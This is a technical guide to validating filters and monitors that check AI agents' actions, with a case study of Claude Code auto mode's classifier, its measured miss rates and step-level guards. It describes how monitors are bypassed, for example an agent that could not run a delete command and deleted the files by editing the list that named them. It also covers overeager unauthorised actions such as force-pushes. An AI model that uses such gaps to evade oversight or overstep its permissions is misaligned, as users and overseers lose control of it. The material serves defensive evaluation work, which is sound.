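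The threshold must stay the same across all the final test sets. *Gate AI* (2026) criticises published evaluations that tune the threshold separately for each benchmark or don't disclose it, and applies one threshold to all 16 of its benchmarks. Some types of traffic can be reserved for the final test. For *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google's researchers used random long-context traffic only in the final test, so the false positive rate on that traffic shows how the probes handle a type of input that wasn't used to design them.

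The team should write down what counts as a pass before it looks at the results. Suppose it will accept a false positive rate of up to 0.5%, and the filter flags 70 of 10,000 new harmless actions. The 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate is about 0.55% to 0.88%, which is entirely above the limit, so the filter fails. The team can use these results to choose a new threshold, but it then needs a new dataset to confirm that threshold, because this one has been used for tuning.

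### A template for the new record

The completed record below uses the invented filter from this section, with a threshold of 0.7. It covers two kinds of harm, with 300 constructed cases for each.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Filter | Name, version, prompt and policy; threshold 0.7 for all tools |
| Agent | Model version, software, tools and permissions during the test |
| Input | User's request, last 20 actions and full arguments of the proposed action; 3% of inputs shortened |
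| Traffic | One million actions in 5,000 sessions over one week of silent running; 12 projects |
| Unit and definition of harm | One proposed action, judged on what was knowable before it ran; written policy attached |
| Labels | Two people, with a third for disputes; kappa 0.72; a model judge chose cases but wrote no final labels |
| False positive rate per action | 0.4% (40 of 10,000; interval 0.29% to 0.54%) |
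| False positive rate by project | 0.1% to 1.3% |
| Harmless sessions with a false alarm | 38% (190 of 500; interval 34% to 42%), counted directly |
| Recall on destructive commands | 90% (270 of 300 independent scenarios; interval 86% to 93%) |
| Recall on credential searches | 76% (228 of 300 independent scenarios; interval 71% to 81%) |
| Recall in live traffic | 83%, from 4,083 flagged and 4,000 unflagged actions in three strata; no reliable lower bound, because the lowest stratum has only 1,000 labels |
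| Base rate and precision | About 1 harmful action in 10,000; 2% of alarms genuine |
| Reason for the threshold | Lowest expected cost at $2,000 per miss and $5 per false alarm; needs 340 review hours a week |
| Confirmation | All rates per action and per session, and recall on constructed cases, come from later weeks and scenarios not used for tuning; one attempt |
| Adversary | None; nobody tried to evade the filter |
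| Not tested | Harm spread over several accounts; instructions passed between agents; sessions longer than 1,000 actions |

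## Claude Code auto mode: one agent monitor under several tests

Test results from agent traffic can depend on test conditions just as much as results from human traffic. For example, Claude Code's auto mode approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic built it for agents and measured it on agents' actions. Several teams have tested it, yet its published miss rates range from about 6% to 81%.

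### How auto mode checks an action

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands or changes files. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts and tended to stop paying close attention to them. Auto mode replaces the prompts with a check that depends on the type of action:

| Tier | Actions | Check |
|---|---|---|
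| 1 | File reads, searches and other tools that can't change anything; actions that the user's own narrow rules allow | None |
| 2 | New files and edits inside the project folder | None |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests, new subagents and changes outside the project folder | Classifier |

Edits to project files skip the classifier because this saves time and developers can review the edits later in version control. Auto mode also suspends any user rule that would allow arbitrary code to run, such as blanket permission for Python commands, because the most dangerous calls would otherwise bypass the classifier.

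The classifier is a general language model with a written policy of more than twenty block rules and a few exceptions. It works in two stages. The model first answers with a single token, block or allow, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it answers allow, the action runs. If it answers block, it receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer is final.

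The classifier's input contains the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something, and removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions. (A separate probe scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.) When Anthropic included both the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. With tool calls alone, it had the fewest misses but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

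Withholding tool results can remove evidence the classifier needs. If an agent cancels job `abc123`, which the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of working around the block. After 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and asks the user. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent would get 20 false denials in about 5,000 checked calls, so few harmless sessions should reach the 20-denial limit unless the false alarms cluster. They may well cluster, because repeated blocks usually result from missing context about the user's infrastructure, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*.

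### The March 2026 results

Anthropic measured false positives on tool calls by its own employees and misses on two sets of harmful actions:

| | False positives on 10,000 real tool calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

A miss rate of 17% corresponds to nine of the 52 overeager actions, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. If the 10,000 calls include reads and edits that skip the classifier, the false positive rate on the calls it checks is higher than 0.4%.

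The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can't catch harmful actions that the first stage missed. It removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also releases some harmful actions. In the earlier example of a million actions, the two stages together block 83 harmful actions and about 4,000 harmless ones. The first stage alone would block about 93 harmful actions and 85,000 harmless ones. Dropping the second stage would therefore add roughly 8,000 false alarms for each additional harmful action blocked.

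In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but accepted weak evidence that the user had authorised it. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, which overwrites a branch's shared history. If this is the main weakness, the miss rate should rise when users give vaguer instructions.

### Vague requests and unchecked edits

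*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested this with AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests for routine operations work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The purpose of each request is clear, but many are vague about the targets, as in "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". For each request, a fixed rule determines which objects the agent may act on, and the environment contains similar objects that it must leave alone.

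The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something:

| | Unauthorised | Missed | Authorised | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the classifier checked | 91 | 64 (70%) | 69 | 22 (32%) |
| File edits that skipped it | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All actions | 142 | 115 (81%) | 111 | 22 (20%) |

The 95% interval for the overall miss rate is 74% to 87%, after allowing for related actions within the same request. Claude Opus labelled the actions, and a human annotator agreed with it on 44 of 50.

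An agent can bypass a monitor without trying to, as the file edits show. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it edited the file that listed them, and auto mode allowed the edit as routine coding. The test used these lists in place of real systems. In many projects, editing such a list would delete nothing, but some companies have a deployment tool that applies configuration files automatically, so editing one can do as much damage as running a command. According to the current documentation, the classifier still doesn't check edits in the working folder, except those to certain protected files.

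Leaving out the file edits lowers the miss rate only to 70%. The classifier also blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions it checked and 32% of the authorised ones, so it did not separate the two groups. For requests involving production systems or other high-impact targets, auto mode as a whole missed somewhat less (75% instead of 88%) but wrongly blocked far more (35% instead of 9%). This suggests that the classifier responded more to how risky an action looked than to whether the user had authorised it.

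### Stating what the agent may touch

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reused the same 128 requests in November with a newer Claude Code, with Sonnet 5.5 as the agent and Sonnet 5 as the classifier. The agent sent the classifier 24 out-of-scope actions and 52 authorised ones. The team then resubmitted the recorded actions to the classifier without running them, once with the original request and once with an added statement of the limits. One statement allowed the agent to delete only development-environment artefacts that belonged to a named owner and component.

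| | Original request | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions missed | 67% (16 of 24) | 8% (2 of 24) |
| Authorised actions wrongly blocked | 42% | 2% |

With so few cases, the 95% intervals for the miss rate are wide, at about 47% to 82% with the original request and 2% to 26% with the limits stated. They don't overlap, so the improvement is real, but its size is uncertain. The classifier's verdicts also varied from run to run. With the original requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs. Compared with the lowest of these counts, stating the limits reduced misses from 42% to 8%.

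Yang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output. For example, a user asked an agent to delete old artefacts for a range of tickets without specifying whose artefacts it could delete. Even a careful human reviewer could not have known from the text that other people's artefacts were off limits.

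This partly excuses the classifier's misses, but a reviewer could still have noticed that the request was unclear. Anthropic's policy treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so the classifier should have blocked many of these actions. The high miss rate therefore reflects both the benchmark's unstated rules and the classifier's inconsistent application of Anthropic's policy.

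The 8% is close to a best case, because the team wrote the limits from the same rules that determined the labels. Real users would state their limits less completely. A limit stated in conversation can also disappear when Claude Code condenses a long session, and the documentation recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that must never happen.

Stating the limits in the request helped the agent even more than it helped the classifier. When Claude Code reran all 128 tasks with the limits stated, it proposed no out-of-scope actions, and the share of tasks ending in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%.

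Switching to a stronger classifier model, Claude Opus 5.5, reduced misses on the original requests from 10 to 1 of the 24. But the model refused all 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so the drop is not evidence of better classification. In a separate set of tasks with planted instructions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134 of 224 authorised actions.

### Planted commands and synthetic attacks

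Anthropic published new results when it made auto mode the default on several plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) planted in paid testers' permission prompts.

In another test, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding runs. Anthropic then hardened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That result combines attacks Apollo had shared with Anthropic and attacks it had held back. On the held-back attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old version missed 12% of the held-back attacks too, the new one missed about 8%, so most of the improvement extended to attacks Anthropic had not seen. However,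 Anthropic does not report false positive rates before and after the change, so some of the gain may come from blocking more actions of every kind.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the monitor, because only about one attempt in 1,100 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with auto mode off.

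### Why the figures differ

| Test | Harmful cases | What made them harmful | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, overeager actions | 52 actions from real sessions | An employee refused the action, or someone flagged it later | 17% |
| March, data leaks | 1,000 generated attempts, many disguised | Designed as leaks | 5.7% |
| April, AmPermBench | 142 actions, including unchecked file edits | Target outside a permitted set | 81% |
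| August, planted commands | 1,053 planted prompts | Chosen as clearly dangerous | 11% |
| August, Apollo's attacks | Synthetic attacks in real coding runs | Designed as attacks | 7% |
| November, original requests | 24 actions that reached the classifier | Target outside a permitted set | 67% |
| November, limits stated | The same 24 actions | The same set, with its rules in the request | 8% |

Miss rates are low where the action itself looks dangerous and high where the harm depends on a permission nobody stated. The miss rate for Anthropic's 52 overeager actions falls in between. Those actions came from real work, but only from cases someone noticed, which may also be easier for a classifier to catch. AmPermBench has the opposite bias because it puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Ji and colleagues therefore warn against comparing their 81% miss rate directly with Anthropic's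 17%.

A rough calculation shows how much of that gap comes from coverage. In AmPermBench, 36% of the unauthorised actions were file edits that skipped the classifier. If the classifier had missed only 17% of the rest, auto mode would still have missed

$$0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.17 \approx 0.47$$

or 47% overall. The unchecked edits would account for the rise from 17% to 47%, and the classifier's errors on the actions it did check for the rise from 47% to 81%.

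The classifier can also miss harm when it does receive the command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks where harmful code was hidden inside tools that the user had asked the agent to run. In one case, `make migrate` updated a database but also dropped three tables. With auto mode, 62.7% of these tasks ended in harm. The figure fell to 6.9% when the team replaced the classifier with a check that first ran each command in an isolated container and examined the effects. The billing agent's test command poses the same problem.

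Wu and colleagues used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so these results don't describe auto mode as Anthropic ships it. They also measured the share of tasks that ended in harm, not the monitor's miss rate. On SABER, another benchmark in their study, that share was 14.8% with auto mode. It was only 19.7% without any approval step, though that setup also used different software around the agent. The 14.8% is close to Anthropic's 17% miss rate, but the two aren't comparable, because an agent that rarely does damage will have a low harm rate even if its monitor misses nearly everything.

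What counts as one action can also change the rates. In AmPermBench, when the classifier blocked a command to restart several services, the agent often tried restarting them one at a time. Each retry counted as a new action, so one disagreement between the classifier and the reference answers could add several false blocks.

The monitor has also changed since March. Its default classifier model was Sonnet 4.6 and is now Sonnet 5. In March, the default rules blocked pushing code directly to a repository's main branch, but the current rules generally allow it. If one of the 52 overeager actions was such a push, allowing it would have been a miss in March but might be correct now. In March, auto mode also ended a run that reached the limit on repeated denials if no user was available to ask. According to the current documentation, the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working.

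### The comparison with a human approver

Anthropic argues that auto mode is fairly compared with a typical user clicking through permission prompts. By August, users were approving 97% of these prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with them turned off. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are inattentive, since most prompts are for safe commands that users should approve. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but users can reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach.

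The planted-command study is better evidence because it gave people and auto mode the same dangerous commands. The 1,053 testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. The totals and head-to-head counts that Anthropic reports give this table:

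| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked 13.6% of the commands. Their block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. The difference between the testers and auto mode is far too large to be due to chance and supports the claim that routine prompts are a poor safeguard.

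The study is much weaker evidence about how auto mode performs in ordinary work. A clearly dangerous command inserted into an unrelated task is easier to recognise than an overeager action, which usually looks like a reasonable next step. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the 1,053 trials provide less information than they would with more varied commands. Anthropic also gives no false positive rate for either side.

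Paid testers may also behave differently from developers working on their own projects. They may have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated, or less careful because they had no code or customer data of their own to lose. The study didn't include reviewers whose job was to look for dangerous commands. Simon Willison, a software developer, accepts that people can't stay alert through constant prompts but points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

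Anthropic also compared real manual-approval and auto mode sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged that 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also leaves out how often the safety systems flagged sessions in each mode. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, flagged sessions with severe harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate.

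Anthropic's comparison is reasonable for choosing a default for a large number of users, because many of them would otherwise approve nearly everything or turn the prompts off. It doesn't settle the choice for a team whose engineers carefully review a few changes to a production database each day. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully, and it still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. Such a team can test its own reviewers by planting imitations of both dangerous commands and unusual but harmless ones among their routine approvals.

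## Deciding whether to keep, adapt or replace the filter, and when to test again

A filter usually passes for some harms and fails for others. If the team in the record template completed earlier had decided beforehand to rely on the filter only for harms where the whole interval for recall lay above 85%, the filter would pass for destructive commands (86% to 93%) and fail for credential searches (71% to 81%). It also raises a false alarm in 38% of harmless sessions, all of which would be cut short if the team ended the session at every flag.

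A reasonable decision would be to keep the filter for destructive commands, have it prompt the user instead of ending the session, and remove the agent's read access to files such as `deploy/production.env`. Most credential searches would then find nothing, even if the filter missed them.

### What each option can fix

Keeping the filter for a narrow job takes the least work. Llama Guard 3 flagged every leak of personal details in TraceSafe, so a team could keep it to detect such leaks, after checking that it doesn't flag legitimate uses of the same details. The approval should name that job, because colleagues will otherwise assume the filter covers everything the agent does.

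Moving the threshold helps only if harmful actions tend to score higher than harmless ones. TS-Guard, the guard model from *ToolSafe*, rates each proposed tool call as safe, controversial or unsafe. On steps from AgentDojo, it caught 89% of the unsafe calls when "controversial" counted as a flag and 53% when only "unsafe" did. The published accuracy figures imply that counting only "unsafe" also cut the false positive rate from about 7.4% to 0.8%. Changing the threshold takes almost no work apart from testing the filter again.

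Changing the filter's input, or what it judges in that input, can matter more than changing the threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 monitor set-ups. On planted instructions, monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUROC of 0.99, while monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52, where chance is 0.5. Much of this gap arises because the benchmark's harmless runs also contain planted instructions, which the agent ignores, so only the agent's behaviour separates them from the harmful runs. A content filter could still help find the planted text.

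Retraining on trajectories has produced large gains on benchmarks. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small general model on more than 20,000 generated trajectories, which raised its average F1 on six agent benchmarks from 58% to 86%. Also training it to pick the applicable policy from a library raised the average to 88%. Llama Guard 4 averaged 42%, and AgentDoG, another guard retrained on trajectories, averaged 80%. However, one of the six benchmarks contains no safe runs, so its scores don't reflect false alarms. The new guard's F1 was 99% on the synthetic ATBench but only 63% on OpenAgentSafety, where agents worked with real tools. The share of unsafe runs may explain part of that difference, but a team should expect less from retraining than the average suggests.

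A second layer is worth adding when it has evidence the filter never receives, such as activity across many accounts. An action check like auto mode can weigh a proposed command against the user's request, although it wrongly allows some commands and wrongly blocks others. A fixed permission limit involves no judgement. If the account that runs tests has no access to the live database, `DB_ENV=production pytest tests/billing` fails whatever the agent's reasons. Such limits protect only what someone thought to list, and they block legitimate exceptions, so they suit actions that are irreversible and rare in normal work.

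More than one row of this table can apply to the same filter:

| Pattern in the tests | Decision | Check before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Good recall on one kind of harm, poor recall on others | Keep it for that kind only | Another safeguard covers each of the others |
| Harmful actions score above harmless ones but below the threshold | Lower the threshold | False alarms per session on fresh traffic |
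| It catches a text in chat but misses the same text in a tool call | Change the input format, and retrain if that isn't enough | The same cases in both formats |
| It misses harms that its policy doesn't mention | Give it the agent's policy; retrain on trajectories if that fails | Recall on a kind of harm left out of training |
| Its verdict is the same with and without authorisation | Add the request and its limits to the input, or use an action check | Pairs that differ only in permission |
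| It flags harmful and harmless runs at similar rates | Remove it | Nobody still relies on it |
| It misses harm that appears only over many sessions or accounts | Add a layer that compares interactions | That layer's recall on the filter's own misses |
| One missed call could do irreversible damage | Set a fixed permission limit | Normal tasks still finish |
| A rate limit stops normal runs but admits a destructive call | Count per person, and cap rows, money or messages | Replay with 20 subagents |
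| An anomaly detector falls silent after the agent's first days | Give the agent its own identity and baseline | A simulated theft from an employee's account |

### Summaries for harm spread over many interactions

A click farm, which fakes interest in adverts, consists of clicks that could each pass for software testing. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described Anthropic's method for finding such harm in February 2025. It works in four steps:

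1. A model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, into a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user wanted and what happened in the real world.
2. The system gathers these summaries, usually for one user. Hundreds of them fit into a single prompt.
3. A model writes a report on the overall pattern of use. The report assigns a level of harm and cites typical interactions as evidence.
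4. The level of harm determines which reports go to human reviewers, who open the cited interactions and decide whether to act.

The prompt contains a list of known harms and an instruction for the model to report any other clearly harmful use. That instruction led the system to flag attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which weren't on the list.

Anthropic staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the interaction was harmful. These figures don't measure the monitor's recall. Sumers and colleagues also compared the harm levels with reviewers' judgements, but they don't publish the results. Reviewers examined the interactions behind a report only if they agreed that it pointed to a violation, so this procedure would have found few misses.

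At those rates, a report on 200 interactions would draw on about eight summaries that were not accurate enough and four that left out something important. These errors hardly matter for detecting a click farm, which appears in nearly all 200 interactions. But a single table deletion happens in one interaction, and if the summary of that interaction omits it, the later stages can't recover it. Hierarchical summarisation is therefore useful for detecting repeated behaviour but a poor substitute for checking individual actions. It also can't block anything, because it works on interactions that have already happened.

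Tian and colleagues later applied the idea to single runs of a computer-using agent, and found that it helped Claude Sonnet 4 more than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A team that changes its summarising model should therefore test the layer again. *Hodoscope* (2026) also extends the idea, summarising each agent action by its purpose and leaving out project details. Two searches for a function in unrelated codebases then fall into the same cluster, which makes it easier for a reviewer to spot behaviour that fits none of the usual clusters.

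Reports on one user at a time would miss an attack spread across twenty accounts that each export 500 customer records. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that pools evidence across accounts as requests arrive. An ordinary monitor scores each request, and the system adds it to a cluster of similar requests from all users. When a cluster contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they form one campaign.

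In simulated traffic, this monitor detected distributed attacks about 30% earlier than an ordinary monitor and added almost no delay for 99% of requests. Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The tests used at most about 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and a large provider would have far more, so the gain in production could be much smaller.

### Guards that check each step

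A filter meant to prevent harm has little time to act. Pramod and colleagues measured the interval between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the call that completes the harm. The median was two messages for planted instructions and ten when a user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. Monitors separated these split tasks from harmless ones well overall, with an AUROC of up to 0.95, but all were poor at raising a flag within that interval.

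TS-Guard checks every tool call before it runs. The published results on AgentDojo steps allow a comparison of both error rates:

| Guard | Unsafe calls caught, of 352 | Safe calls flagged, of 868 |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 89% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 62% |
| ShieldAgent | 97% | 54% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 4% |

TS-Guard clearly has the best balance, but its false positive rate of 7% per call would still cause at least one false alarm in about 79% of harmless 20-call sessions if the alarms were independent. The rate on routine work may be lower, because many of the safe calls in the test came from runs that also contained an attack.

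The response to a flag can affect how many of the users' tasks an agent completes. *ToolSafe* compared ending the run with sending the guard's reasons back to the agent so that it could choose another step. With GPT-4o as the agent, attackers' tasks succeeded in 56% of runs without a guard and in about 1% with either response. The agent completed 27% of users' tasks without a guard, 21% when a flag ended the run, and 43% when it received the guard's reasons. With a smaller Qwen model, the feedback barely changed the share of users' tasks completed.

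Each check took 1.36 seconds, or about four and a half minutes in a session of 200 calls. The feedback also lengthened the agent's input by 36% with GPT-4o and 89% with the Qwen model, although both agents needed fewer steps.

### Monitors that read internal states

A guard model's internal activations can contain information that its verdict doesn't reflect. *Agent Safety From Within* tested this with pairs of trajectories that had identical messages and actions and differed only in the definition of the tool the agent called. The verdict scores of three guard models ranked the unsafe trajectory higher no more often than chance, but a weighted sum of the guards' activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly.

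The paper's own monitor, TACIT, uses such a readout. It passes the finished trajectory through an unmodified language model and classifies the resulting activations, without generating any text. Because the activations come from this model, TACIT doesn't need access to the agent's internals.

| | TACIT | Best open guard tested |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, with training data from all six benchmarks | 86.2% | 62.3% |
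| Average score on benchmarks left out of training | 65.7% | 61.1% |
| Time per verdict | 40 ms | 53 ms |

The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 for unsafe runs and the F1 for safe runs, so a filter that flags everything scores poorly. TACIT's lead falls from 24 points to less than 5 on unfamiliar benchmarks, so most of its advantage depends on labelled trajectories that resemble the traffic it will judge. A team that has a few thousand of these can train TACIT quickly, since the simplest version took about 22 minutes. The tests used complete trajectories, so a team that wants to block actions would have to test TACIT on unfinished ones.

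### How much a second layer adds

The value of a second layer depends on how it does on the cases that the first one misses. If the first layer misses a share $m_1$ of harmful actions, the two together miss

$$m_1 \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

Return to the filter that catches 83 of 100 harmful actions in a million and raises 4,000 false alarms. The team adds a second filter that catches 80 of the 100 and raises another 4,000 false alarms on other actions:

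| Of the first filter's 17 misses, the second catches | Combined recall | New false alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|
| 14, about what independence would give | 97% | About 290 |
| 2 | 85% | 2,000 |
| 0 | 83% | No extra catches |

The second filter has a recall of 80% in every row, so its recall alone can't justify buying it. The team should run it on cases that the first filter missed. The example record already contains 102 such cases (30 destructive commands and 72 credential searches). Two chat guards with similar training data will probably miss many of the same cases, while a permission limit or a count of deleted rows fails for different reasons.

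### Changes that end a record's validity

A validation record describes one filter in front of one agent, and either can change without anyone touching the threshold. Each of these changes calls for a new test:

| Change | Why the old rates may no longer hold | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| New agent model | It writes, plans and oversteps differently | All harmful cases and a new silent trial |
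| New tool | It brings harms that no test case covers | New cases from a hazard analysis of the tool |
| New permission | The same command can now do more damage | Labels and threshold for the affected actions |
| New agent framework | It changes the format, shortens context differently or lets some actions skip the filter | The exact input that reaches the filter |
| New user group | Its requests may be vaguer, in other languages or more often harmful | False alarms and base rate for that group |
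| Higher volume | Alarms outgrow the reviewers, and rate limits start to bind | Review hours and a replay of the limits |
| New version of the filter | The vendor may have changed its model or policy | All cases, at the old threshold |

An increase in volume is easy to overlook because it can leave recall and the false positive rate unchanged. If the agent in the example went from one million actions a week to five million, reviewing a week's alarms would take 1,700 hours instead of 340, and far more alarms would go unread.

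A filter can also fail without any visible sign. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. They then added noise to the embeddings to imitate an update of the language model, and left the classifier unchanged. Its AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance, and 72% of its errors came with a confidence above 80%. Its average confidence fell by only 14%, so monitoring that average would have given little warning of the failure.

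The noise was probably larger than the paper suggests. Sahoo and colleagues describe it as a turn of about 1 degree. But in their formula for random noise, a magnitude of 0.02 applies to each of 896 dimensions, which gives the noise a total length of about

$$0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.6$$

compared with 1 for the embedding. That is a turn of about 31 degrees. The experiment also involved no real model update. It is good evidence that a broken classifier can remain confident, but it doesn't establish how often updates break one.

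The risk is greatest for probes that read the agent's own activations, such as those of Cunningham and colleagues, because a new agent model produces different activations from those the probes were trained on. TACIT avoids this problem by keeping its own model fixed, although a new agent would still give it different trajectories to judge.

As a simple safeguard, the team can keep a fixed set of, say, 100 harmful cases that the filter caught and 100 harmless ones that it passed, and automatically rerun the filter on them after every update. If recall had fallen to 50%, the filter would now miss about half of the harmful cases. Passing this check doesn't replace the tests in the table, because the old cases can't include the new agent's mistakes.

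### Rules for reusing tested components

Other fields have long had to decide when a component's good record in one setting justifies using it in another. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), its guidance unit used practically the same software as Ariane 4's. Horizontal speed built up five times as fast on the new rocket, which pushed a value in the software past its limit and caused the unit to shut down. The function that failed had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The backup unit gave no protection against this fault because it was identical, and it had failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier.

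The old record was correct, because the value could not get that high on an Ariane 4 flight. The project partners had agreed to leave the new flight path out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on it, and the full simulations used a stand-in for the unit. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault. In *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency promised to run real flight paths through the unit's electronics in future tests. Replaying agent logs through a chat filter is the same kind of test.

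Engineers of industrial safety systems can claim that old software is "proven in use", but only under strict conditions. The international standard *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2016) requires them to document the inputs, order of functions and timing expected in the new use, all of which must have occurred with the same relative frequency in the earlier use. The claim is allowed only for the lower two of four safety levels. Omron, an automation equipment maker, explains that a related part of the standard calls for analysis and testing if the earlier conditions differ in any way. A chat filter placed in front of an agent would plainly fail these conditions, because its inputs and their order, timing and frequency have all changed, though the rules weren't written for statistical classifiers.

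US bank regulators are more flexible. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced guidance from 2011 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance advises banks that extend a model beyond its original application to consider further analysis of the new use and to review their existing controls. A bank that must use a model before validation is complete should pay closer attention to the model's limitations and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. A team can do the same while it retests a filter, for instance by restricting the agent to a test environment.

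The guidance is not binding, and it excludes generative and agentic AI. It might still cover a simple classifier, but probably not a guard model that generates its verdict. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other agencies, announced a request for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

In the European Union, obligations for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice describes how to meet them. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to update their risk report when a material change, such as access to new tools or a new kind of use, undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. The code doesn't cover a company that only puts a bought filter in front of its own agent. Neither the code nor the bank guidance sets a minimum recall or a maximum false positive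 rate for a reused filter, so the team has to choose and justify its own pass marks.

### Sign-off list

The person who approves the filter should be able to confirm each of these points:

1. The filter's version, policy and threshold, and the agent's model, tools and permissions, match those in the validation record.
2. The approval names the harms that the filter covers, and another safeguard covers each remaining harm on the team's list.
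3. Recall meets the pass mark for every covered harm, on independent cases that nobody used for tuning.
4. The share of harmless sessions with a false alarm is acceptable, and reviewers have enough hours for the expected alarms.
5. The live filter receives the same input as in the test, including when the software shortens a long run.
6. The filter can tell authorised actions from forbidden ones that look the same, or a separate check does so.
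7. A fixed permission limit protects everything that the team could not restore.
8. The team has tested any second layer on the first layer's misses.
9. The agent's software has a defined response to a flag, a timeout and an unreadable verdict, and the team has tried all three.
10. Someone who didn't build or choose the filter has examined the results and had the authority to reject it.
11. A named person hears about every change in the table of triggers before it goes live and can delay it.
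12. The fixed set of test cases runs after every update, and the approval has an expiry date.
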